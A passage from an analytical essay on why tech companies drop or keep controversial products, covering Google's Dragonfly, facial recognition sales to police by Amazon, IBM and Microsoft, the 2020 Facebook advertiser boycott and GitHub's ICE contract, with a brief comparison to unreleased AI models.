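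The last row is an upper limit, not a forecast. An investment column in Fox Business valued a 10 percent share at $2 billion and said even that might be too optimistic, because it assumed Google could charge as much as Baidu. The Chinese partner would presumably also have taken a cut. But the column suggested that search could have helped Google enter faster-growing Chinese markets such as cloud services.

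Nobody outside Google knows what value management gave p. If management saw a 20% chance of winning a third of the market, the expected revenue was about $1.1 billion a year. If it saw a 5% chance of winning a tenth, the expected revenue was about $83 million a year. Before subtracting K, even the lower figure is eight times what Google was earning from Maven.

In July, before there was any campaign, Gomes told the team that China was "clearly the biggest opportunity to serve more people that we have". This is the best evidence of what management expected. But he may have been exaggerating to motivate people who had spent a long time on a project with no launch date, and a billion new users in China would not necessarily bring in as much money as the same number elsewhere.

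Google could also keep the code and try again later. Gomes had spoken of maintaining "optionality" in case relations between the two governments suddenly improved. When it stopped in 2018, Google gave up the benefit of launching soon, but not necessarily the Chinese market for good. Because it refused to rule out a return, it gave up less than it would have by promising to stay out permanently.

Dragonfly was still peripheral to Google's business under any realistic forecast, and it was also toxic. It fits the claim that companies give up products that are both, but, as with Maven, we can't tell which property mattered.

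### Would Beijing have blocked it anyway?

Google needed the Chinese government's approval to launch and never received it. Managers told the Dragonfly team that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed the negotiations. Beijing had avoided close dealings with other American technology companies, and China had strong technology companies of its own. Perhaps Google abandoned the product because it was making no progress, and the protests had little to do with the decision.

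Some signs suggested that approval was possible, though none amounted to a licence. Beaumont, who had an obvious interest in sounding confident, told staff in July that, apart from the trade talks, there was a "positive consensus across government entities" in favour of letting Google back. On August 6, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted that Google was welcome to return if it obeyed local laws, according to Pandaily. Pandaily also reported that Baidu's shares had fallen 8 percent on the day of the leak, so investors at least thought Google's return was likely enough to matter.

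The timing is a better argument against this explanation. The trade war was already the main obstacle in July, when Google was telling engineers to be ready to launch at short notice. Waiting for Beijing would explain holding back a finished app, as Gomes proposed, but not why Google took away the data that engineers needed to finish it. By December, the project had leaked, people had protested and the privacy team had intervened, although relations with China may also have looked worse by then. Beaumont himself feared that the leak had ruined the chance of an early launch.

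The two explanations also overlap. Worsening relations with China made approval less likely, which lowered C. They also made an American company that helped Chinese censors a more attractive target in Washington, which raised D. Most likely, the campaign stopped the work, and Google had little to lose by stopping because it lacked approval. It is impossible to tell from this case whether Google would have resisted the same campaign if it had held a licence from Beijing.

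### Comparison with unlaunched AI models

Like Dragonfly, an unreleased flagship model earns nothing. Google's decision is evidence that a company will abandon an unlaunched product even if about 300 people have worked on it and it could bring in billions of dollars. It also suggests that the months before launch are a good time to object. Poulson worried that once a product is ready, power passes from the engineers to "a small group of people". Before then, reviewers can withhold data or approval, if company rules let them and managers follow those rules.

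But far more revenue usually depends on an unreleased flagship model. Google had no search customers in China to lose, whereas an AI lab may lose existing customers if it cancels its next model and a rival releases one. Suppose a lab expects a new model to add $10 billion a year in sales, and expects to lose $5 billion of its existing $20 billion to rivals if it cancels. Ignoring costs, cancelling would lose the lab $15 billion a year, a third of which is revenue it already earns.

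The lab's valuation may also depend on that model, which would make the model core revenue before anyone uses it. Alphabet's valuation can't have depended much on Dragonfly, since hardly any investors knew it existed. A lab that is ready to launch and needs nobody's permission also has a much higher p than Google had while it waited for Beijing's approval.

Demands for delay differ in the same way. Google gave up little by postponing an app it was not yet allowed to release. In the example, a three-month delay could cost the lab up to $3.75 billion, though probably less if most customers would wait.

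## Facial recognition at IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook

Amazon's sale of face recognition software to police is a cleaner comparison than Maven or Dragonfly, because Amazon gave two different answers to the same demand within about two years. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, revealed the sales in May 2018, and Amazon defended them until early 2020. It suspended them in June 2020, two days after IBM left the business and a day before Microsoft promised not to sell to US police. Nothing suggests that the business grew or shrank much between 2018 and 2020, so something other than its size must explain why Amazon changed its answer.

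Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database. Police can use it to compare a suspect's face in a security video with thousands of mug shots. Amazon has sold it since 2016 as one feature of Rekognition, a cloud service that also identifies objects in pictures.

None of the three companies reported revenue from face recognition separately, but police can't have contributed much. Orlando's police department was one of only two in Amazon's pilot programme (Detrick, *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*, 2018). Microsoft had no US police customers when it made its promise (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). Amazon's revenue in 2019 was about $280 billion, so police would have had to pay it about $28 million that year to supply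 even 0.01 percent.

### Two years of refusals

The business of selling facial recognition to police drew opposition almost as soon as the public heard of it. By the summer of 2018, 70 civil rights, religious and community groups, hundreds of thousands of petitioners and some of Amazon's shareholders and employees had asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Privacy SOS. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied to the groups that June. He wrote that nobody had reported any abuse of the software by police, that it helped to prevent human trafficking, and that other companies also sold such services, according to Biometric Update's summary, *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*.

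Orlando let its contract lapse the same month, but Amazon did not change its policy. When the ACLU compared photos of members of Congress with a set of mug shots, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon did not change its policy after that test either.

In May 2019, Amazon shareholders voted on a resolution asking the board to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to civil and human rights violations (WTVR, *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren’t going away*, 2019). The resolution won 2.4 percent of the vote. A milder resolution, which asked only for a study of the harm to civil rights and privacy, won 27.5 percent (Dastin, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*, 2019).

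Open MIC, which organised the milder resolution, said 37 percent of independent shareholders supported it, excluding the 16 percent of shares controlled by Jeff Bezos, then chief executive (Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*). A resolution asking for a similar study won 40.69 percent at a later annual meeting, according to PRI's *Rekognition*. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risk, but hardly any were willing to tell Amazon to stop the sales. The board had little to fear from the resolutions because they were only requests.

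CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, was still defending police use of Rekognition in February 2020. For two years, then, Amazon kept a product line that was peripheral to its business and bad for its reputation. If the simplest version of the claim were right, Amazon would have dropped the line in 2018.

### The accuracy studies

Much of the campaigners' evidence came from three researchers, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru ran each company's software on photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they had sorted by gender and skin tone.

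All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's software misclassified 34.7 percent of them but only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rate was 6.3 percent overall but 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women, so a company that published only its average would have hidden the problem.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether photo quality could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the South African members, who included both darker- and lighter-skinned people and whose photos were similar in quality to the European ones. In that group, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one else (*Gender Shades*), so photo quality did not explain the whole gap.

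In August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same set of faces and added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
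| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Neither Amazon's software nor Kairos's made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

The three companies named in the first study all released better versions within seven months. This was also a concession, but an easy one, because a more accurate product is worth more to buyers and the companies may well have gained more than they spent. IBM also measured its progress generously. It reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only results in which its software was at least 99 percent confident.

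Amazon disputed the test. It told The Varsity (2019) that guessing someone's gender is "facial analysis", while police use "facial recognition", which matches one face to others, and that nobody can judge the accuracy of recognition from a test of analysis. It also said the researchers had not used its latest version. Amazon was right that these are different tasks, and neither study measured how often police would get a false match. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching algorithms from across the industry in 2019. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

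The ACLU objected to police surveillance of faces on grounds of privacy and free speech as well as bias, and a program that never made a mistake would be even better at surveillance. Improving the software's accuracy therefore met one demand but not the larger one, that companies stop selling it to police.

Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits Buolamwini and Raji's research as "instrumental" in exposing the bias. The research probably did a lot to make face recognition a national issue. But Amazon knew about all of this research by the end of 2019 and was still refusing to stop in February 2020, so the studies cannot explain why it gave in that June.

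### Three promises in four days

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. On June 8 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Krishna also opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology.

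Amazon followed on June 10 with a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It would still let organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon did not answer questions about whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, according to an Associated Press report in Courthouse News.

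On June 11, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". A spokesperson confirmed the promise to VentureBeat but gave no further detail about its scope.

IBM abandoned a general-purpose product for every customer, Amazon suspended sales to one type of customer for a year, and Microsoft gave up only sales that it might have made later. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some campaigners called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt". The ACLU (2020) welcomed the pause but pointed out that Amazon had taken two years to act.

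### What became of the promises

Amazon's pause was narrower than it first sounded. Its statement of June 10, 2020 referred to "police use" without limiting the purpose. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the service terms, which did not mention the moratorium on June 24 and by June 26 limited it to criminal investigations (Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*). In 2022 Amazon told shareholders that it had paused use "in connection with criminal investigations" in June 2020, as if that had been the original wording. Amazon may have intended this limit from the start, but readers could not have known that from the first announcement.

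In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause without setting an end date (ACLU, 2021). It gave no reason, according to the Associated Press. The moratorium was still in the AWS service terms in May 2026. It covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and police may still use the feature to look for missing persons.

Federal agencies such as the FBI seem to fall outside it. The same terms set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations:

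- A trained person has to examine the evidence before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency has to disclose publicly how it uses face recognition.
- It needs a court order or similar independent review for sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in an emergency.

AWS would hardly need these rules if its moratorium already stopped every such agency from using the feature.

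In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, with the stated aim of finding items such as weapons, explosives and nudity in images and video. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell reporters whether the FBI had access to the face recognition features, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, which may be true, but only because the moratorium names police departments.

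A former employee, Charles Forrest, has also accused Amazon of breaking its promise. Forrest, who sued the company in Britain, claims that UK police ran Rekognition on millions of mug shots in a national database. Amazon denies breaching the moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified Forrest's documents when it described them in *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

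The phrase "general purpose" also allowed IBM to keep selling some facial recognition. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not a general-purpose product and the Home Office would not use it for mass surveillance. IBM was right on a literal reading, but in the same letter it had asked Congress to reconsider whether police should use the technology at all, and few people who read it would have expected IBM to build a face-matching system for police three years later. The whole contract was worth about 0.1 percent of IBM's 2023 revenue, so this was still a peripheral business.

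Microsoft instead extended its promise. It wrote the ban on US police departments into the conditions for its cloud face services and later barred US police from using generative AI for face recognition through its Azure OpenAI service, according to Biometric Update. Microsoft had no US police customers in 2020, so it had no existing sales to win back.

### Facebook's face tagging

From 2010, Facebook used face recognition to scan the photos people uploaded and suggest which of their friends were in them. It did not sell the technology, and the feature earned no revenue directly, though it presumably encouraged people to tag each other and spend more time on a site that makes its money from advertisements.

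A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015, and in February 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement, about 0.8 percent of Facebook's 2020 revenue. That November the company, newly renamed Meta, switched off its facial recognition feature and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

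Meta owed the $650 million settlement whether or not it kept face tagging, so only the threat of further claims could have been a reason to end the feature. That threat was serious. Texas sued over the same feature in February 2022, and Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Ending the feature stopped new claims from building up, though it did not protect Meta from claims about the past.

The law is a weaker explanation for why Meta acted in November. In 2019 Meta had started asking users to opt in to face recognition, which should already have reduced the legal risk. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified to the Senate about harms that Facebook's own researchers had found, and the company's reputation was unusually bad. In its November 2 announcement, Meta cited growing public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention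 Haugen. Neither reason was new that autumn, so the bad publicity may have affected the timing. The feature earned no direct revenue to offset the legal risk and the damage to Meta's reputation.

Meta never gave up facial recognition. When it ended face tagging, it said it still saw a use for the technology in tasks such as getting people back into locked accounts. In 2024 it began testing facial recognition for that purpose and for catching scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

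In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. The feature appeared to be for identifying people in view of the camera, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Meta had put core components into the app as early as January but had not switched the feature on, and it described its work as exploratory. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it one day after WIRED's discovery. The title of *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) suggests that Meta did so quietly.

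Deleting unused code costs almost nothing, and Meta can put it back in any later update. Pressure on the company has continued. In September two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. In October Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the wider privacy risks of the glasses and asked for a reply by November 25 (Mangalam 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Meta sells the glasses, so a feature that made them more attractive could bring in revenue, which face tagging never did directly. Giving up NameTag for good could cost Meta more than the 2021 shutdown did.

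### Why the companies gave in when they did

Low revenue can't explain the timing of the pauses in police sales, because those sales were tiny in both 2018 and 2020. The software's poor reputation can't explain it alone either, since Amazon had already withstood two years of criticism over bias and surveillance. Legal liability was the main threat to Facebook, but no comparable case was forcing Amazon, IBM or Microsoft to stop selling to police. San Francisco and a few other cities had restricted or banned the technology by then, which reduced the number of possible customers but didn't make Amazon pay damages.

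The disruption cost in Luders's model rose suddenly after Floyd's murder. Selling surveillance tools to police now tied a company to the subject of nationwide protests, and Congress was paying attention. Amazon wrote in its statement that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge". IBM's exit made Amazon more conspicuous, and Amazon's pause did the same to Microsoft. The three decisions came within four days and each company was partly reacting to the others, so they are closer to one test of the claim than three.

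The protesters were marching against the police, not Amazon, so Amazon could not end the protests by conceding. Conceding could only make it less of a target, and part of the benefit was escaping the embarrassment of being in the facial recognition business. From outside, a rise in disruption cost would have looked much the same as a rise in the business's toxicity.

The surge in disruption cost best explains why the companies gave in during June 2020, but pressure alone doesn't explain why Amazon has kept its pause for six years. Google returned to military work, and Amazon could easily have resumed sales to police in June 2021, when the protests had died down and the original pause was due to expire. It extended the pause instead, likely because sales to police departments were worth too little to justify the bad publicity, especially as its terms still let federal agencies buy. IBM did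 return to police work, when a $70 million contract was available in a country where its promise had attracted less attention.

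## The 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook

The protests that led IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to pull back from sales to police in June 2020 also set off a campaign against Facebook over the posts it allowed. In late May, President Trump wrote on Facebook that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", and the company left the post up. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a group that fights antisemitism, said extremists were using Facebook to plan how to disrupt the protests. According to *Facebook ad boycott organizers keep the pressure on* (Jenkins, 2020), the ADL asked for an urgent meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg but did not get one.

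On June 17 the ADL and its partners launched Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies not to buy advertisements on Facebook or Instagram during July. The partners included the civil rights groups NAACP and Color of Change, the media reform group Free Press, Common Sense Media, Mozilla and Sleeping Giants. More than 400 companies had joined by July 2, among them Microsoft, Verizon and Starbucks. Ortutay and Seitz put the number at 900 by July 7, and by the end of the month Stop Hate for Profit counted more than 1,100.

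Facebook earned 99 percent of its 2019 revenue from advertising, so the boycott targeted its core revenue. But Greenblatt told Jenkins that the organisers did not expect to change the company's finances and wanted "to make a point about the platform".

### Why the threat was weak

Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers in July 2020, up from 8 million in January, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). About one in 8,000 of them joined the boycott. The boycotters were much bigger than the average advertiser, but Facebook did not depend heavily on big advertisers. The largest 100 supplied 16 percent of its ad revenue in the second quarter, and an analyst on the company's earnings call recalled that their share had been about 20 percent four years earlier (Rev's *Facebook FB Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020)).

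Most big advertisers did not join. Fortune (2020) reported that 90 of the top 500 took part, and that some Unilever brands kept buying ads at a lower level after the company publicly joined. Home Depot, which spent $179 million on Facebook ads in 2019, was still among the top advertisers in July.

Estimates of the spending withheld come mostly from Pathmatics, a company that tracks online advertising. Hsu and Lutz (2020), in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, used Pathmatics data on the 100 biggest advertisers. The nine that had formally announced a pullback cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $500,000. Fortune's figure is larger because it covers the top 500 advertisers, which cut their spending by $80 million between July 1 and July 17. At that pace, the cut would have reached about $146 million by the end of July, or 2 percent of Facebook's average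 monthly ad revenue that quarter.

Even the larger figure is a rough guide. It includes companies that never joined the boycott and may have been saving money in a recession, and it leaves out hundreds of smaller boycotters. It also differs from Facebook's loss, because Facebook sells its ad space by auction. When Coca-Cola stops bidding, someone else gets the space, usually for a little less.

Even a much bigger boycott might not have hurt Facebook decisively. The Wall Street Journal estimated that Facebook would have lost 9 percent of its global revenue if all its top 100 advertisers had left for a full year, according to MediaPost's *Zuckerberg Said Advertisers Will Be Back 'Soon Enough'*. Jack Shafer of Politico expected the company to come out bigger and stronger, as YouTube had after advertisers left it in 2017.

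### The boycott and the pandemic

Facebook's ad revenue grew throughout 2020:

| Quarter | Ad revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $17.4 billion | 17% |
| April to June | $18.3 billion | 10% |
| July to September, including the boycott | $21.2 billion | 22% |
| October to December | $27.2 billion | 31% |

Fortune (2020) concluded from the third-quarter results that the boycott "didn't do much to dent" revenue. That is probably right, but the growth rate alone can't show it, because the pandemic was changing revenue by far larger amounts. In the first weeks of April, when businesses were closing, ad revenue was flat compared with the year before. It then recovered as shops moved online and bought ads to find customers. In its results for the boycott quarter, Facebook (2020) said that this shift had increased demand for advertising. A loss of about $100 million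 would not have been noticeable against that increase.

In the first three weeks of July 2020, Facebook's ad revenue was only about 10 percent higher than a year earlier, and Facebook (2020) listed the boycott as one of four reasons for expecting similar growth for the whole quarter. Ad revenue for the quarter grew 22 percent. If July's growth stayed at 10 percent, and revenue was about equal in each of the same three months of 2019, then revenue for August and September together must have grown by about 28 percent.

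If the boycott had caused that whole gap, it would have cost Facebook about $1 billion in July. The top 100 advertisers together spent slightly less than that in an average month of the previous quarter, and only nine of them had announced that they were pulling back. So most of the gap must have had other causes, such as the pace of the recovery.

A few companies stayed away much longer than a month. *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* (Abril, 2020) reports that Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were still boycotting in November, though Lego had moved some of its spending to Instagram, which Facebook owns. Microsoft, Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, cut its spending from an average of $5.1 million a month to almost nothing.

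### "Or to any percent of our revenue"

The Information obtained a transcript in which Zuckerberg told employees on June 26, before the boycott formally began, that it threatened Facebook's reputation and its relations with partners more than its finances. He guessed that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" and said Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small part of its income, "or to any percent of our revenue".

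In public, Facebook said it was acting on principle. "We make policy changes based on principles, not revenue pressures," a spokesperson told Fox Business (*Zuckerberg says advertising boycott won't change Facebook's principles*). Sandberg told investors on July 30 that Facebook was working on hate speech "not because of pressure from advertisers" but because it was right.

The two statements are compatible, but Zuckerberg's private reasons were partly tactical. He pointed out that the big advertisers in the boycott supplied little of Facebook's revenue. He also said that a threat makes it harder to do what someone wants, because complying then looks like capitulation and "sets up bad long-term incentives" for others to try the same thing. This concession cost doesn't depend on the expense of carrying out a particular demand, so a company with this worry might refuse even a free change.

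There is also some evidence that Zuckerberg was acting on conviction. In January 2020, months before the boycott, he had said that the growing calls to censor content made him "really uncomfortable". He also controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, so investors could not overrule him. But nobody has tested whether he meant "any percent", because the boycott put only a very small percentage of revenue at risk. A chief executive who wants a boycott to collapse also has good reason to say that it can't work at any size.

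### The ten demands

Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, met the organisers on July 7. In NAACP's *Statement from Stop Hate For Profit on Meeting with Facebook* (2020), the coalition complained that they had tried to address only one of its ten demands, the civil rights executive. Facebook did more over the following months, though it met none of the ten in full:

| Demand | Result | What Facebook did |
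|---|---|---|
| 1. Permanent civil rights staff, led by a top-level executive | Partly met | Announced a senior post on July 8, 2020, created a team that October and hired a vice president in 2021 |
| 2. Regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Partly met | Promised an audit in summer 2020 and published one on May 17, 2022 |
| 3. Audits and refunds for ads shown beside content it later removed | Refused | Offered no automatic refunds on July 7, 2020 |
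| 4. Removal of groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, antisemitism, violent conspiracies, Holocaust denial, or vaccine or climate misinformation | Partly met | Began acting against the Boogaloo movement by July 2020 and banned QAnon and Holocaust denial that October |
| 5. Policy changes to reduce radicalisation and hate | Partly met | Tightened several hate speech and harassment rules between June and November 2020 |
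| 6. No more recommending of hateful or conspiracist groups | Partly met | Gave no answer on July 7, 2020, but said in January 2021 that it would keep political groups out of its recommendations |
| 7. Automatic flagging of hateful posts in private groups for human review | Refused | Made no commitment on July 7, 2020 |
| 8. An end to politicians' exemption from the rules, and removal of voting misinformation and politicians' calls to violence | Partly met | Added voting rules from June 26 to November 2020 but kept politicians exempt from fact-checking |
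| 9. Expert teams to review identity-based hate and harassment | Refused | Made no commitment on July 7, 2020 |
| 10. Access to a live employee for victims of severe harassment | Refused | Declined on July 7, 2020 |

The evidence for the refusals comes largely from the coalition's account of the meeting, but Facebook offered nothing on those points in its statement afterwards. A year later, Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* called progress on the demands "minimal at best". That seems a bit harsh about the hate speech rules but fair about most of the other demands.

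Of Facebook's concessions, campaigners can most plausibly claim credit for the civil rights post. The NAACP said it "directly happened because of our demands". Meta (2021), formerly Facebook, said it created the civil rights team because of an audit of its civil rights record, which ran from May 2018 to July 2020. Both can be true, since civil rights groups had also asked for that audit. The coalition wanted an executive at the highest level of the company, but Roy Austin, whom Facebook hired, was a vice president and deputy general counsel with a team of nine.

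The outside audit was much narrower than the one campaigners had demanded. The accounting firm EY examined the figures in Facebook's report on content it had removed in the last quarter of 2021 and found them "fairly stated" (Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*), meaning that Facebook had counted correctly under its own definitions. In its questions for advertisers of June 29, 2020, Stop Hate for Profit (2020) had asked for annual audits that would also cover content that Facebook allowed but civil rights groups considered hateful.

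Facebook made more changes to its rules on speech than to anything else on the list. During the boycott it told advertisers that it was expanding its ban on white nationalism and would prohibit calls to harass people, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Announces Additional Changes in Response to Advertising Boycott*. By November it had also banned blackface and certain stereotypes about Jewish people.

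It is doubtful how much of this the boycott caused. Zuckerberg said the voting rules he announced on June 26 had been in development for months and came from the civil rights audit. In October, he told investors that the bans on QAnon and Holocaust denial reflected a greater risk of violence, not a change in philosophy, according to AllMind's *Q3 2020 Facebook Inc Earnings Call*. His explanation is believable, because most advertisers had returned by then and a presidential election was days away. Facebook did not decide to keep political groups out of its recommendations for the long term until after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

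Advertisers mainly wanted to keep their ads away from hateful posts, a smaller request than removing the posts. Facebook agreed to let the Media Rating Council, an industry body, audit its controls for this, and to work with an advertisers' group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. Heineken resumed buying ads in August, citing commitments based on that group's four-point plan, according to Digiday. In September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with the advertisers on common definitions of hate speech. Facebook could therefore win back the companies whose spending gave the campaign its force without satisfying the groups that had organised it.

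### What survived January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech. That same week, on the day Meta closed its diversity programmes, its head of civil rights, Austin, announced that he was leaving, and members of his team moved to different parts of the company, according to The Verge's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*. The civil rights operation that Facebook had promised during the boycott lasted a little over four years as a separate team.

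Meta kept some of its hate speech rules. It removed restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, as Roth reported, which undid some of the protection the coalition had wanted. But its rewritten policy still banned Holocaust denial and blackface. Rules against misleading people about how to vote also seem to have survived. Meta began recommending more political content again, which weakened its partial answer to the sixth demand. The EY audit was already complete, so there was nothing to reverse.

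Facebook began fact-checking in 2016, so it was not a concession to the 2020 boycott. In its eighth demand, the coalition asked Facebook to stop exempting politicians from fact-checking. Meta has now ended fact-checking in the United States, which in effect extends the exemption to everyone there.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund left Meta's civil rights advisory group over the changes, according to Digital Watch's *Meta under fire for scrapping diversity and moderation policies*. Its departure was a public rebuke but did not itself reduce Meta's revenue. Axios (2025) described the changes as part of Zuckerberg's embrace of Trump, who was about to return to office. If so, the pressure that mattered most to Meta now came from Trump's side rather than from civil rights groups.

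### Did the demands that touched advertising fare worse?

The boycott does not prove that a technology company refuses to bend when its core revenue is at stake, though people often take it that way. That claim is about the cost of meeting a campaign's demands, and most of the demands on Facebook concerned moderation. The revenue that advertisers withheld counts towards the disruption cost instead.

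The demand for refunds concerned that business most directly. If one ad in every thousand had qualified, refunds would have cost Facebook about $84 million in 2020. In its questions of June 29, the coalition went further and asked for refunds even when Facebook's rules permitted the content beside the ad. Facebook refused the request, which would have made the cost hard to predict and given advertisers a reason to dispute their bills.

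Facebook gave way fairly easily on other advertising matters. On June 26 it announced a higher standard for hateful content in ads, and the coalition complained that it had not done the same for groups and posts, where hate was a far bigger problem. In October Facebook rejected ads that discouraged vaccination, and it stopped accepting new political ads in the week before the election. Each of these steps turned away paying customers, but only a few. Facebook also eventually limited its recommendations of groups, which could reduce ad revenue if people spent less time on the site.

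The three demands that would have needed more staff were less successful than the advertising demands as a whole. Facebook made no commitment to human review in private groups or to expert teams, and it declined to offer live support. If one percent of its 1.8 billion daily users had needed to speak to an employee once a year, at $10 a call, live support would have cost about $180 million, or 0.2 percent of its 2020 revenue. Facebook could easily have afforded that, but it is more than the top 500 advertisers would have withheld in July at the pace Fortune reported, and Facebook would have had to pay it every year. When a campaign's disruption costs a company so little, the company can refuse even a cheap demand that doesn't threaten its core revenue.

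A commitment to free speech does not explain the pattern well either. Facebook turned down requests for refunds and live support, which would not have restricted anyone's speech. Yet within months it banned Holocaust denial, even though Zuckerberg had in 2018 defended leaving such posts up. A principle of never rewarding threats would fit better, since it would explain why the company refused so much in July and was so careful to give other reasons for the changes it did make.

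The moderation demands probably threatened advertising less than the response to them suggests. Reddit, which also depended on advertising, removed more than 2,000 hateful forums that summer, and YouTube and Twitter took action against white supremacists and conspiracy theories. In a retrospective, Stop Hate for Profit counted these among the campaign's biggest wins and said the companies "clearly hoped to avoid such targeting". They may have had other reasons, since the protests put pressure on every platform. But none of them seems to have thought that removing this material would endanger its main source of revenue.

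## Cases that do not fit: small contracts kept and core terms changed

Facebook could refuse demands in 2020 that would have cost it little to meet, because the boycott hardly hurt it. A year earlier GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, had refused to drop a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), though dropping it would have cost even less. The contract was worth less than $200,000, about what Microsoft took in every 50 seconds, and refusing hurt GitHub more than losing that money would have. If companies readily drop business that is both small and embarrassing, this contract should have been among the first they dropped.

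### GitHub's contract with ICE

ICE bought a licence for GitHub Enterprise Server in April 2016. The software runs on the customer's own computers, and GitHub had no staff working on ICE's projects. A former employee told Motherboard that some staff had wanted to cancel the contract since early 2017. ICE's part in separating migrant children from their parents gave them a stronger reason. GitHub renewed the licence in August 2019.

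On October 9 GitHub (2019) published a memo in which its chief executive, Nat Friedman, condemned family separation and called the revenue from ICE "not financially material" but would not cancel the contract. Instead, he promised $500,000 to nonprofits that help immigrants, more lobbying against the policies, and free legal help for unaccompanied children. The donation was more than two and a half times what ICE had paid.

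It did not calm the staff. Employees published an open letter the same day asking GitHub to cancel the contract "no matter the cost", and workers at Microsoft circulated a letter supporting them, according to Bergen and Bass's *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (2019). By mid-November at least five people had resigned and several speakers had withdrawn from GitHub's annual conference, according to Axios' *Microsoft's GitHub attracts the spotlight amid controversy* (2019).

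Management also changed its arguments. Friedman had said that GitHub could not see how ICE used the software. Two weeks later the chief operating officer, Erica Brescia, told staff that ICE seemed to have set it up in several divisions, including the one that deports people. She added that cutting ICE off could hurt immigrants, because poor technology led to lost case files and wrongful deportations. Raices, a Texas group that gives immigrants legal help, rejected the claim that nonprofits wanted ICE to have better technology, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract* (2019).

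At an internal meeting, an employee asked Friedman whether GitHub could decide independently of Microsoft. According to a transcript obtained by Motherboard, he said that taking a very different position would have been "very challenging", because "the government customers and the policymakers see us as a single company".
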